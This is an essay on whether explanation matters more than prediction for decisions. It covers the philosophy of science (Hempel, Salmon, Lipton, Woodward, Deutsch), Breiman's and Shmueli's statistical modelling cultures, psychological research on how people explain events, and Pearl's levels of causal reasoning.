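# Does explanation matter more than prediction? Causes, forecasts and opaque models in decision-making

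## What explaining and predicting mean, and how they come apart

A prediction is a statement of an outcome not yet observed, and its value depends on how often, or how closely, it turns out right. An explanation is information about what caused an outcome, given in answer to a "why" question. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s over whether the two are the same thing. Statisticians later took up a version of the argument, when some of their best predictive methods turned out to provide no information about causes. The distinction matters for decisions because a person who has to act may have one without the other.

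Sailors before Newton could predict the tides but not explain them. They worked out high water from the position and phase of the moon, without knowing why the moon and tides were connected. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of the debate, the philosopher Salmon guesses that if they had any explanation, it was that God had put the moon there as a sign for mariners. Doctors can explain paresis, a late form of syphilis, but cannot predict which patients will develop it. It strikes only people whose syphilis has run through its earlier stages without penicillin, so when a patient has it, the doctor knows why. Yet only about a quarter of people with untreated latent syphilis ever develop paresis, so the safer forecast for any one of them is that they will not. Sailors could still use their forecasts to enter harbour on the right tide, and doctors can still act on their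 explanation by giving penicillin to everyone with latent syphilis.

### Causes, interventions and opaque models

Giving penicillin is an intervention, which means changing one factor from outside rather than observing that it has changed. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second or its probability. For a single past event, we can express this idea as a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the patient had never caught syphilis, she would not have developed paresis.

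A counterfactual of this kind can hold even if the event was never likely. Following the philosopher James Woodward, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* sketches a condition for when a radioactive source explains a cat's death. The source explains the death if someone brought it in and the cat died, if the cat would have lived without it, and if the source has some chance of killing on other occasions too. The death need not have been probable. An explanation also doesn't have to list everything that led up to the event. Often it answers only why one thing happened rather than another, which philosophers call a contrastive explanation.

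An opaque model, often called a black box, is a predictive model that turns inputs into an output in a way people cannot follow. A viewpoint article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the example of GoogLeNet, a 2010s model with 22 layers and millions of parameters that sorts images into 1,000 categories. According to the article, written by a machine-learning researcher who had moved into social science, the builders of such models do not care why a model predicts well, only that it does. Opacity and the absence of causes often go together, but they are separate matters. A tide table worked out from the phases of the moon is easy to follow, but it does not give the cause of the tides.

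### The claim that explanation and prediction share one form

For a time many philosophers thought that the sailor's and the doctor's predicaments were signs of unfinished science. The classic statement of this view is Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then climbs. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. It climbs because the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Some statements in this explanation describe particular conditions (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot), and others are general laws about how heat travels and how materials expand. Together they entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

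On their account, every sound explanation has this form and meets four requirements. The description of the event must follow logically from the conditions and the laws. The premises must include at least one general law that the derivation needs. They must also be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and they must be true.

None of the four requirements depends on whether the event has already happened. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore concluded that the difference between explanation and prediction is merely "of a pragmatic character". Someone who supplies the laws and conditions after the event is explaining it, while someone who derives the event from them before it occurs is predicting it. Philosophers came to call this the symmetry thesis.

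The thesis implies that an account that could not have served as a prediction, had anyone thought of it in time, is not yet a full explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim gave the example of a car that turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have derived the accident from that fact alone, so the remark is at best a fragment of an explanation. They were less critical of how newspapers explained the collapse of American cotton prices in the autumn of 1946. The newspapers had traced it to one large speculator in New Orleans who began to sell, and to smaller ones who panicked and followed. That explanation implicitly relied on laws of supply and demand and of economic behaviour, but nobody could state those laws precisely, so it too was incomplete.

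This is a demanding standard, and most everyday explanations fail it. The philosopher Kitcher lists four main types of objection to Hempel's approach, the first being that people accept many statements as explanations without being able to turn them into derivations. This objection came from Michael Scriven, who gave the example of a car radiator that burst because the car stood outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10°F. If somebody doubts this explanation, one can cite the law that water expands when it freezes. Scriven held that the law then justifies an explanation that was already complete, whereas Hempel held that the explanation was incomplete without it.

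### The cases that broke it

One of the symmetry thesis's two claims is that every sound prediction could serve as an explanation. The barometer counts against this claim. Suppose that a storm always follows a sharp drop in the reading. From that law and today's drop, anyone can derive tonight's storm in the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required. But the drop does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Forcing the needle down by hand would not produce a storm, which shows the practical difference between observing a change and making one. The tides are a slightly different case, because the moon really was their cause. The sailors knew the regularity but not how the moon and the tides were connected.

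Explanation also depends on the direction of causation, as a flagpole example that Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger shows. Given that light travels in straight lines, we can derive the length of the pole's shadow from the height of the pole and the elevation of the sun, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. We can also use the same law to derive the pole's height from the sun's elevation and the length of the shadow. A surveyor may find that inference useful, but few people would accept it as the reason the pole is as tall as it is. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but lighting up the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. Because the derivation works in both directions and causation runs in only one, we can't identify the explanation from logical form alone.

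Scriven attacked the other claim, that every explanation could have been a prediction. In 1959 he argued that evolutionary biology explains what has evolved without forecasting what will evolve, and he added the case of paresis. Salmon thinks the attack only partly succeeds. The 1948 paper dealt only with strict deduction from laws without exceptions, where the claim is safe because it amounts to saying that a conclusion follows from its premises. Both of Scriven's cases involve chance, so they count against the wider theory that Hempel published from 1962 onwards. That theory requires only that the premises make the event highly probable, but the probability of paresis is just a quarter.

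Even so, paresis is only a partial example of explanation without prediction. Diagnosing syphilis greatly improves a forecast of the odds, because the risk of paresis is about 25% for people with untreated latent syphilis and zero for everybody else. The explanation therefore helps predict a patient's risk, though it cannot support a yes-or-no forecast about that patient.

Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* recounts that most philosophers had dropped the symmetry thesis by the late 1960s. Douglas also notes that when Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in a 1965 volume, he cut a paragraph that located the importance of explanation in its "potential predictive force", the power to anticipate events and to some extent control them. Yet the volume's title essay, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, still names the wish to foresee changes, and if possible control them, as one of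 two great motives for science. Douglas accepts the counterexamples to the symmetry thesis but thinks the reaction to them went too far, because explanation and prediction can depend on each other without being logically symmetric.

### Two cultures of statistics

Statisticians met the same division in their work. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a box that takes in input variables and produces outcomes. The analyst sees only the inputs and outcomes, and may want to predict the outcomes for future inputs or to learn how nature connects inputs with outcomes.

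Breiman saw two cultures pursuing these goals. The data modelling culture assumes a mechanism linking inputs to outputs, such as a linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. Its members estimate the weights, check whether the model fits the data they already have, and treat the weights as facts about the world. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the mechanism as complex and unknown. Its members look for any function that turns inputs into accurate outputs, such as a decision tree or a neural network, and judge it by how well it predicts cases that were not used to build it (its out-of-sample accuracy). Breiman, who was arguing for the second culture, estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first and 2% to the second.

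Breiman had come to his view as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether chemical compounds contained chlorine, without paying a trained chemist to study each one. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure and their mass spectra, which show the pattern of fragments each compound breaks into. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectra, then tested it on the other 5,000. It was right for 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without. This counts as prediction, although the chlorine was there all along, because the tree had no access to the answer. An attempt to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels 12 hours ahead, using regressions on more than 450 weather variables, visibly failed the same sort of test because it gave too many false alarms.

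Breiman complained that data models seldom ran that risk. He described a study of university salaries that regressed pay on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient on gender was statistically significant, and people took it as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had shown that salaries arise in the way the regression assumed. He wrote that such conclusions are about the model's mechanism and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. Two models can fit the same data equally well and still give different accounts of how the data arose.

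Breiman held that algorithmic models could give more reliable information than data models as well as better forecasts, so his two cultures do not divide into one for explanation and one for prediction. By information he meant how inputs and outcomes are associated in nature, and an association need not be causal. Barometer readings, for example, are associated with storms but do not cause them. Twenty years later, Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling*, found that data modelling had perhaps lost some ground within statistics but was still the leading practice in the natural and social sciences. They also described a hybrid culture, in which researchers use machine learning to help estimate causal effects.

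### Modelling to explain and modelling to predict

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, draws the distinction that Breiman left blurred. She defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as the use of a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. The same data may serve both purposes, but the modeller's approach differs from the start. An explanatory modeller uses theory to build a function that represents a causal process, then tests existing hypotheses with it. A predictive modeller needs only associations, and derives the function from the data to predict new cases.

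Her examples show how this changes the choice of variables. The barrel in which a wine ages helps explain its quality but is useless for a forecast made while the grapes are still on the vine. Missing entries in a company's accounts may be an excellent predictor of fraudulent reporting, even if they don't cause it.

Researchers often confuse explanation with prediction. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, only seven of which had carried out proper predictive modelling or testing. The usual mistake is to report how well a model fits the data that produced it and call that predictive power. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, so a model can score high or low on either. Sailors, for example, navigated by Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy long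 after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

### How a truer model can predict worse

A further difference is mathematical, and it is the least intuitive. Let Y be the outcome in a new case and f̂(x) the model's prediction from the inputs x. The expected prediction error (EPE), the average squared gap between the two, splits into three parts:

EPE = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is the noise in the outcome, which would remain even with the correct model and perfect estimates. Bias is the error that comes from giving the model the wrong form, for example by leaving out a real cause. Var(f̂(x)) is estimation variance, which arises because a different sample would have produced somewhat different coefficients, and so a different prediction. An explanatory modeller tries above all to keep bias low, since a biased model misdescribes the causes. A predictive modeller wants only to minimise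 the total error, so will accept some bias if that reduces estimation variance by more.

Suppose an outcome has two uncorrelated causes, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The weaker cause has a true coefficient of 0.3, so raising it by one unit raises the outcome by 0.3 on average. The noise has a variance of 4, and a researcher has 20 cases. Each coefficient she estimates adds about 4/20 = 0.20 to the expected squared error. Dropping the weaker cause removes that 0.20 but adds a squared bias of 0.3² = 0.09.

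| Part of the expected squared error | Both causes in the model | Weaker cause left out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.09 |
| Estimation variance | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Total | 4.40 | 4.29 |

The model that leaves out a real cause predicts better, but only by 0.11 on an error of 4.40, and the advantage depends on the small sample. Shmueli reports a general inequality under which dropping one predictor improves prediction as long as the noise variance exceeds what that predictor contributes over the whole sample. Here the noise variance is 4 and the predictor contributes 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. That contribution grows with every case added and overtakes the noise variance at about 44 cases, after which the true model predicts better. Very noisy data, weak causes and predictors that largely duplicate one another all favour the simpler, less true model.

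More data therefore closes this particular gap, but even after a million observations the barometer would still predict storms without causing them. And someone who could easily raise the weaker cause in the example to improve the outcome would learn nothing about that cause from the model with the smaller error.

Famine shows why the difference between explaining and predicting can matter for policy. Daoud and Dubhashi describe early-warning systems, run by international bodies and the US aid agency, that use machine learning to forecast where famine will occur. They also describe an old dispute about why famines happen. Thomas Malthus held that population outgrows the food supply. Amartya Sen showed that people can starve even when there is enough food, if they lose the income to buy it. If Malthus is right, governments should grow more food, and if Sen is right, they should reduce inequality.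 Governments cannot tell which policy to choose from a forecast of the next famine, however accurate, while a correct theory of famine may be a poor guide to where the next one will occur. Anyone with a limited research budget therefore has to decide when to fund an explanation rather than a better forecast.

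## How people explain events, and why causes satisfy them more than probabilities

For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how people explain events and which explanations they accept. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on the subject. Miller, a computer scientist, wrote it for colleagues who were trying to build AI systems that could explain their own decisions, because he thought most of them relied on intuition about what makes a good explanation. The survey deals mainly with everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened, rather than scientific explanations of general relationships.

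Miller drew four main findings from the survey. People explain why an event happened instead of something else. They select one or two causes from many, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and fit an explanation to the listener.

### Why this rather than that

Miller holds that every why-question calls for a contrastive explanation, which means explaining why one event happened rather than another. Using the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, he calls the first event the fact and the second the foil. People seldom state the foil, but the right answer depends on it. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the person expected her to leave it shut, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

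Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, applies the idea to paresis, the late form of syphilis that posed a problem for Hempel's theory. Smith's syphilis explains why he developed paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, did not, but it doesn't explain why Smith developed it and Doe, who also had syphilis, did not. Lipton's rule is that a good explanation cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the history of the case used for comparison. So whether a doctor has explained a patient's paresis depends on whom she is comparing the patient with.

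The psychologist Ann McGill tested whether people explain a choice differently when the comparison changes. People who explain why a roommate chose to study chemistry tend to mention something about the roommate, while people who explain their own choice tend to mention something about chemistry. This may not be a bias, because the first group may be comparing the roommate with other students and the second comparing chemistry with other subjects. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) reports that the difference shrank greatly when McGill made the comparison explicit by asking, "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?"

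Chin-Parker and Cantelon, whose work Miller describes, found something similar with pictures of robots. They asked some participants to describe the robots and others to explain why each belonged to its category. The participants who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories.

Miller reports that the philosopher Van Bouwel and a colleague do not accept that all why-questions have a foil. They think some people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that these people need an unbroken chain of causes rather than a single difference. They think contrastive questions come mostly from people who have met something unexpected.

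### One cause out of many

Even with a foil, there are usually too many causes to list. A train crash, for example, may have depended on the train's speed, its load and a bent rail. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré proposed that people compare the crash with the normal case. If the train usually travels safely at that speed with that load, people call the bent rail the cause and treat the speed and load as background.

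In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) turned this proposal into a psychological theory and tested it with short stories. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Participants learned that almost everyone trips over Linda, that Ralph trips over almost every partner, and that he has almost always tripped over her before. In another, Sally buys something at a supermarket. Almost everyone buys something there, Sally buys something at almost every supermarket, and she has almost always bought something at this one.

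The two stories give the same pattern of information. According to an earlier theory, people look only for whatever varies with the event, so they should find no cause in either story. Participants did see nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion, but they explained Ralph's stumble by something special about Ralph and something special about Linda. Hilton suggests that they filled in a missing fact from their own experience. Most people buy something on most visits to a supermarket, so Sally seems ordinary, but most dancers trip over their partners only sometimes, so Ralph and Linda seem unusually clumsy.

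Cheng and Novick (1991) proposed a rival account of how people tell causes from background conditions. In their account, people look for the factor that varies with the effect across a set of comparison events, and the context determines which events those are. Across the train's usual journeys, for instance, speed and load stay the same, so only the bent rail can vary with whether the train crashes. Hart and Honoré's account also picks the bent rail. But Cheng and Novick's account makes the choice of a cause depend on a difference in probabilities, which suggests that people may be using statistics even when they don't mention them.

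People also consider whether someone meant to do something and whether they were allowed to. Hilton and colleagues asked participants to explain a road accident caused by ice. In different versions, the water that froze came from a storm, someone who wet the road by accident, or someone who sprayed it deliberately. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

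Samland and Waldmann told participants about a university department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the stationery cupboard. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, leaving none. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the assistant's. When breaking a rule led to a good outcome, the gap was small. Hilton concludes that in settings like this people use "cause" to mean something close to "morally or institutionally responsible".

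### Causes, probabilities and simple explanations

Miller argues that citing a probability or a statistical relationship explains less well than citing a cause. A statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself. He labels this finding, his third, "Probabilities probably don't matter", but he accepts that they matter to whether an explanation is true, and he treats truth, or at least likelihood, as necessary for a good explanation. He adds that the likeliest explanation is not always the one a person finds best.

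One of his examples is a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. She will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. It would help to know why most of them did, and even more to know what went wrong in her own paper. In another example, which he borrows, someone draws a ball from a bag of red balls and asks why it is red. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a bad answer, and "somebody painted it" is a better one. But the fact about the bag is a good answer to why the person drew a red ball, because the contents of the bag caused that.

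These cases are persuasive, but they are not experiments. The closest to a direct test in Miller's review is a set of experiments by Prasada and Dillingham. They separated properties a thing has because of its kind, such as a queen bee's stinger, from those that merely tend to go with the kind, such as the mark beekeepers paint on most domesticated queens. Participants thought the first type made much better explanations. Most of the other experiments Miller cites here are about whether people choose the most likely explanation, which is a different question.

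Read and Marcus-Newhall gave participants a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has an upset stomach. She might have stopped exercising, developed mononucleosis (glandular fever) and caught a stomach virus, each of which would explain one symptom, or she might be pregnant, which would explain all three. Participants preferred pregnancy to the three causes together, and preferred explanations that covered more of the symptoms, whether they were rating how good an explanation was or how probable.

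Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that this result does not show a preference for simplicity. If the four conditions are about equally common, one of them is more likely than the other three occurring together, so participants may only have been choosing the more probable explanation. Their own estimates fit that reading, since in every story the probabilities they gave the three separate causes multiplied to less than the probability they gave the single one.

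In his lecture *Explainable AI*, Miller (2020) used a version of the example in which the simpler explanation is less likely. A patient has weight gain, fatigue and nausea. The doctor puts the chance that she has stopped exercising at 80%, mononucleosis at 50%, a stomach virus at 50% and pregnancy at 15%. These figures are illustrative, not medical data. If the first three causes are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is higher than the 0.15 for pregnancy. Pregnancy still seems the better explanation. Miller asked his audience to choose between the two explanations but did not report how people answered.

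Lombrozo had already tested a similar choice, using invented diseases so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. An alien has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. When participants did not know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. In a separate condition, where either of two diseases could have caused both symptoms, 92% chose the more common one. So people value both simplicity and probability when only one of them distinguishes the explanations.

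Her second experiment set the two against each other. She told 144 participants how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers between groups. In one group the single disease was 15 times as likely as the pair, and in another the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease. Fewer people chose the single disease as it became less likely. When the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third still chose the single disease, though that group had only 18 people.

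As a group, the participants behaved as if they had started out thinking the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair, and had then adjusted correctly for the numbers. When the pair was twice as likely, this starting assumption still favoured the single disease by two to one. The same assumption would turn Miller's odds of 0.15 to 0.20 into three to one in favour of pregnancy. This is only a rough guess, since it moves from invented diseases to familiar conditions and from two causes to three.

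About half the participants gave probability as the reason for their choice, including some who chose the less likely explanation. Most (69%) could also solve a problem about the chance of two things happening together, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the pair of diseases. Lombrozo interprets this to mean that people use simplicity to estimate a probability they don't know. In a later experiment, participants could overcome their preference for the simpler explanation when the information clearly showed that the complex one was more likely.

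People do not always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults in which this preference was strong when one or two causes had to account for two separate effects, weaker when they had to account for one effect, and reversed under a third arrangement of causes. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, note that simple explanations are generally more probable before the evidence is considered but often fit the evidence less well. Leddo and colleagues found that people thought "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" was a more likely explanation of his trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", although two things can never be more probable together than either one alone.

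Statistics also help people find causes. Hilton reports that when participants had full information on how an outcome varied with the person, the object and the occasion, their causal judgements came very close to those of a formal statistical analysis. So people may want an explanation to mention causes rather than frequencies, even when they used frequencies to find the causes.

### Why a cause explains

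Lipton's essay gives a philosophical account of what knowing a cause adds, starting from the difference between knowing that something is so and understanding why. If a competent computer adviser tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented, you have an excellent reason to believe it but no idea why it happened. Similarly, someone with an accurate forecast has good reason to expect an event but may not understand why it will happen.

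Lipton then asks what understanding consists of. He prefers the view that to explain something is to give information about its causes, because it easily handles two cases that are difficult for an alternative view. The alternative is that we understand an event when we have good reason to believe it happened. This doesn't distinguish the adviser's customer from someone who knows why the disc is fragmented. It also has trouble when an event is the main evidence for its own explanation. For example, an owner who finds a teddy bear in pieces on the living-room floor concludes that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's behaviour explains the mess, though the mess is the only direct evidence of it.

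An event's effects can tell us a great deal about it, but only its causes explain it. Lipton suggests that this is because causes make the difference between the event happening and not happening. They are "handles" by which someone could in principle have prevented it. A cause still makes this difference when nobody can act on it, as with the motion of a distant galaxy.

Lipton argues that causes explain less well when they don't make a difference to the outcome. Suppose a fox kills a rabbit in a wood full of foxes. The fox's position just before the kill was a cause of the rabbit's death, but if that fox had missed, another would probably have caught the rabbit. With far fewer foxes, the rabbit would probably have lived. The number of foxes therefore better explains why the rabbit died, even if one fox's movements explain how. It is also what someone would need to change to protect rabbits.

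Lipton says he is "far from confident" that this view is right. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, and some good explanations do not seem to cite causes. If someone throws a bunch of sticks spinning into the air and photographs them as they fall, more will be near horizontal than near vertical, because a stick can point in many horizontal directions but only two vertical ones. This explanation of a statistical pattern is satisfying, and it relies on geometry. People who want an explanation may therefore want to know what an outcome depends on, which is usually a cause but sometimes is not.

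### Explanation as conversation

Miller's fourth finding is that explaining is a social act, in which one person tries to fill a gap in what another knows. Hilton argues that explanations follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. Speakers should say what they believe to be true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear.

Slugoski and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, tested whether people follow these rules when they explain. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both George's character and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a listener, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed that the listener already knew about George, some that the listener knew about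 the circumstances, and some that the listener knew about neither. They tended to cite a single unusual factor that they thought the listener did not know about. Participants therefore explained the same event differently without disagreeing about what had caused it.

These habits can also affect predictions. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Some participants also read irrelevant details about him. The details led people to predict higher grades when David studied 3 hours and lower grades when he studied 31. Participants seem to have assumed that nobody would mention the details unless they mattered. In a later study by Tetlock and colleagues, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the details had been picked at random.

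### Reasons for actions

Many of the events people want explained are human actions, which they often explain with reasons rather than physical causes. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose theory Miller recommends, found that people explain intentional behaviour mostly by the person's beliefs and desires. They ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book, but not for falling over. With O'Laughlin, he also found that explanations of group behaviour depend on the kind of group. To explain why unconnected shoppers had all come to one store, participants tended to mention background facts, such as a sale. To explain why a group of friends had come, they tended to say that the friends wanted to spend the day shopping together.

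The German sociologist Max Weber made this kind of explanation central to social science in the early twentieth century. He held that sociologists should seek interpretive understanding, a grasp of what an action means to the person doing it, and use it to explain the action causally. An observer can see that a man is chopping wood, but understanding why requires knowing whether he is working for a wage, gathering fuel for himself or working off his anger. Weber regarded even a convincing interpretation as only a plausible hypothesis about the cause until someone had checked it against what people actually do. The sociologist Duncan Watts later accused many of his colleagues of confusing an intelligible account with a causally correct one.

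In *Why?* (2006), the American sociologist Charles Tilly divided the reasons people give one another into conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts. Conventions and codes are formulas, which people judge by whether they suit the occasion. Stories and technical accounts describe causes and effects. The table applies his categories to a driver who has knocked a cyclist off her bicycle.

| | Everyday reasons | Specialist reasons |
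|---|---|---|
| Formula | Convention: "Sorry, I just didn't see you." | Code: the driver broke the rule on giving way. |
| Causes and effects | Story: he had been up all night with a sick child and was hurrying to work. | Technical account: at that speed, on a wet road, the car needed a longer distance to stop. |

Tilly argued that the right kind of reason depends on the relationship between the people involved, and that people give reasons partly to confirm or repair that relationship. A stranger may accept the convention, while the cyclist's family may feel they deserve the story. This limits the claim that people want causes. A court that asks whether the driver broke a rule may be satisfied without learning much about why he broke it.

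### Wanting causes and deciding well

There is good evidence for the descriptive claim that people often want causes and are more satisfied when they get them. A decision-maker needs to know whether decisions go better when people know the causes, which is a normative claim that needs its own evidence. In the experiments on contrast, selection and simplicity, researchers recorded which explanations people gave, chose or rated highly, but did not test whether those people then made better decisions. Surveys in which people ask for explainable AI systems have the same limitation.

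An explanation that satisfies people may be wrong. More than a third of one group in Lombrozo's experiment preferred one explanation even though another was ten times as likely. In her next experiment, people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common the disease involved was. A health official who made that mistake might order too much of one medicine and too little of another. A satisfying explanation can also make people think they understand more than they do.

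People may also choose a cause for reasons that have little to do with the decision. The professor and the assistant had each taken one pen, and stopping either of them would have left a pen in the cupboard. Participants still named the professor as the cause, which helps more in deciding whom to blame than in deciding how many pens to order. The person giving the explanation may also have other aims, such as winning the listener's trust, and Miller observes that a convincing explanation may then work better than the most likely one.

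His example of the patient shows how much a decision can depend on something other than the best explanation. Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe a drug that can harm a foetus. A 15% chance of pregnancy is a good reason to test first, whether or not pregnancy seems the best explanation of the symptoms. The doctor needs to know both the probability of pregnancy and what the drug would do.

On Lipton's account, causes are still often useful because people control events through them. He suggests that this is why we care so much about explanation, but that our interest now goes far beyond practical needs, much as a habit of keeping things that might be useful can turn into stamp collecting. If so, wanting an explanation is weak evidence that a particular decision requires one.

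Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, measure an explanation directly by what it does for the listener's choices:

Goodness of an explanation = expected reward after hearing it − expected reward without it

On this measure, an explanation that does not change the listener's choices has no value, however satisfying it is, and one that leads to worse choices has negative value. Often the speaker does not know what the listener has to decide. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose measuring instead how well the explanation would equip the listener to change the outcome by altering one factor. Knowledge of causes then has value whether or not anyone finds it satisfying, but this substitute assumes that the listener's decision involves changing the outcome being explained.

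## The argument that causes are needed to act and to cope with change

People often want to change an outcome rather than just know it in advance, and the practical case for explanation starts from that. In steps, the argument is:

1. To choose between actions, a decision-maker needs to know what would happen if she took each one.
2. Acting changes the world, so the conditions that produced her data may no longer hold once she has acted.
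3. A forecast built from passive observation relies on associations that held under the old conditions, and some of them may not survive the change.
4. Knowledge of causes tells her which relationships will survive.
5. So she needs knowledge of causes, however accurate her forecasts have been.

The argument also covers changes the decision-maker did not choose, such as a new disease or a move to a different population. The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is more doubtful, because people may know something is a cause without knowing whether it works the same way elsewhere.

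### Seeing, doing and imagining

Like Lipton, the philosopher James Woodward treats causes as things that someone could in principle manipulate to change an outcome. An intervention, in his sense, must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, so a doctor testing a drug must not also move the patients who take it to a better ward.

For Woodward, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different. Some relationships hold under more interventions than others, and explanations based on them are more useful to a person who wants to act. Woodward also stresses that probabilities alone do not establish causes. An investigator must start with some causal information, a rule the philosopher Nancy Cartwright put as "no causes in, no causes out".

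The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. The answers can differ between levels, as in an invented school where 50 of the 100 pupils are struggling. The struggling pupils score 50 in an exam without a private tutor and 60 with one, while the others score 80 without a tutor and 90 with one. Parents mostly hire tutors for children in difficulty, so 40 of the struggling pupils have one, but only 10 of the others do.

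| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What is the average mark of pupils who have a tutor? | 66, against 74 for those without |
| Intervention (doing) | What would the average be if the school gave every pupil a tutor? | 75, against 65 if nobody had one |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Anna is struggling, had a tutor and scored 60. What would she have scored without one? | 50 |

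Pearl writes the first answer as E(mark | tutor) = 66, the expected mark of a pupil who is seen to have a tutor. He writes the second as E(mark | do(tutor)) = 75, where "do" stands for an intervention.

A forecaster who knew only which pupils had tutors would be right to expect lower marks from the tutored pupils. But a head teacher who banned tutors because she concluded that they do harm would lower the school's average from 70 to 65. She could avoid the mistake by assigning tutors at random, or by comparing only pupils who were equally able beforehand. Either method would show that tutoring adds ten marks on average, but the answer to the question about Anna would still depend on the assumption that it adds ten marks for her.

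### The oracle that explains nothing

The physicist David Deutsch (1996) makes a stronger claim, that even perfect prediction would not be enough. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, he argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions. He imagines that an alien scientist gives us an oracle that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing.

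If engineers gave the oracle the design of a spaceship and the plan for a test flight, it could predict how the ship would perform. But it could not have designed the ship, and if it predicted an explosion on take-off, it could not tell the engineers how to prevent one. To do that, they would first have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would save money and test pilots' lives by replacing experiments, but would not replace theories. He adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives us the result of any experiment we manage to carry out.

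One reply is that this oracle is far more powerful than a forecast built from passive observation. Experiments are interventions, so the oracle can predict the result of any action we might take. After it first predicted an explosion, the engineers could thicken a fuel line in the design and consult it again. If it then predicted that the ship would survive, they would have learned what made the difference, which on Woodward's account is a large part of an explanation. They could also use a computer to test millions of designs with the oracle and build one that worked, without anyone knowing why. Deutsch is right that a single prediction would not tell them how to prevent the explosion, but many predictions might.

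The engineers would still have to choose which designs to ask about. A ship with 100 parts, each available in ten versions, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible designs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone who understands heat and thrust can rule out nearly all of them without asking. The search also covers only the parts that somebody has thought to list, so trying different propellers would never produce a jet engine.

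A cleverer user could ask what blueprint a thousand engineers would draw if they worked on the problem for fifty years. The answer might contain a design that nobody had yet imagined, but the user would still be relying on an explanation, worked out by the engineers in the predicted experiment. Deutsch's argument is therefore more convincing about invention than about choosing between options already on a list.

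Deutsch accepts that for a few purposes, such as weather forecasting, people might be almost as satisfied with pure prediction as with an explanation, if the prediction were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are incomplete and imperfect, so it helps to know the reasons behind them. He would take more precautions against a windy day if forecasters expected the wind to come from a distant hurricane rather than from a nearby area of high pressure. A forecast that also gave the chance of the hurricane arriving would serve him just as well, but he would need to know to ask for it.

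In a 2007 essay, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued that a belief should constrain what a person expects to experience. This seems to favour prediction over explanation. A student who learns that a novelist is "post-utopian", but expects nothing different from the novels, has learned only a phrase. Similarly, an explanation that fits whatever happens gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

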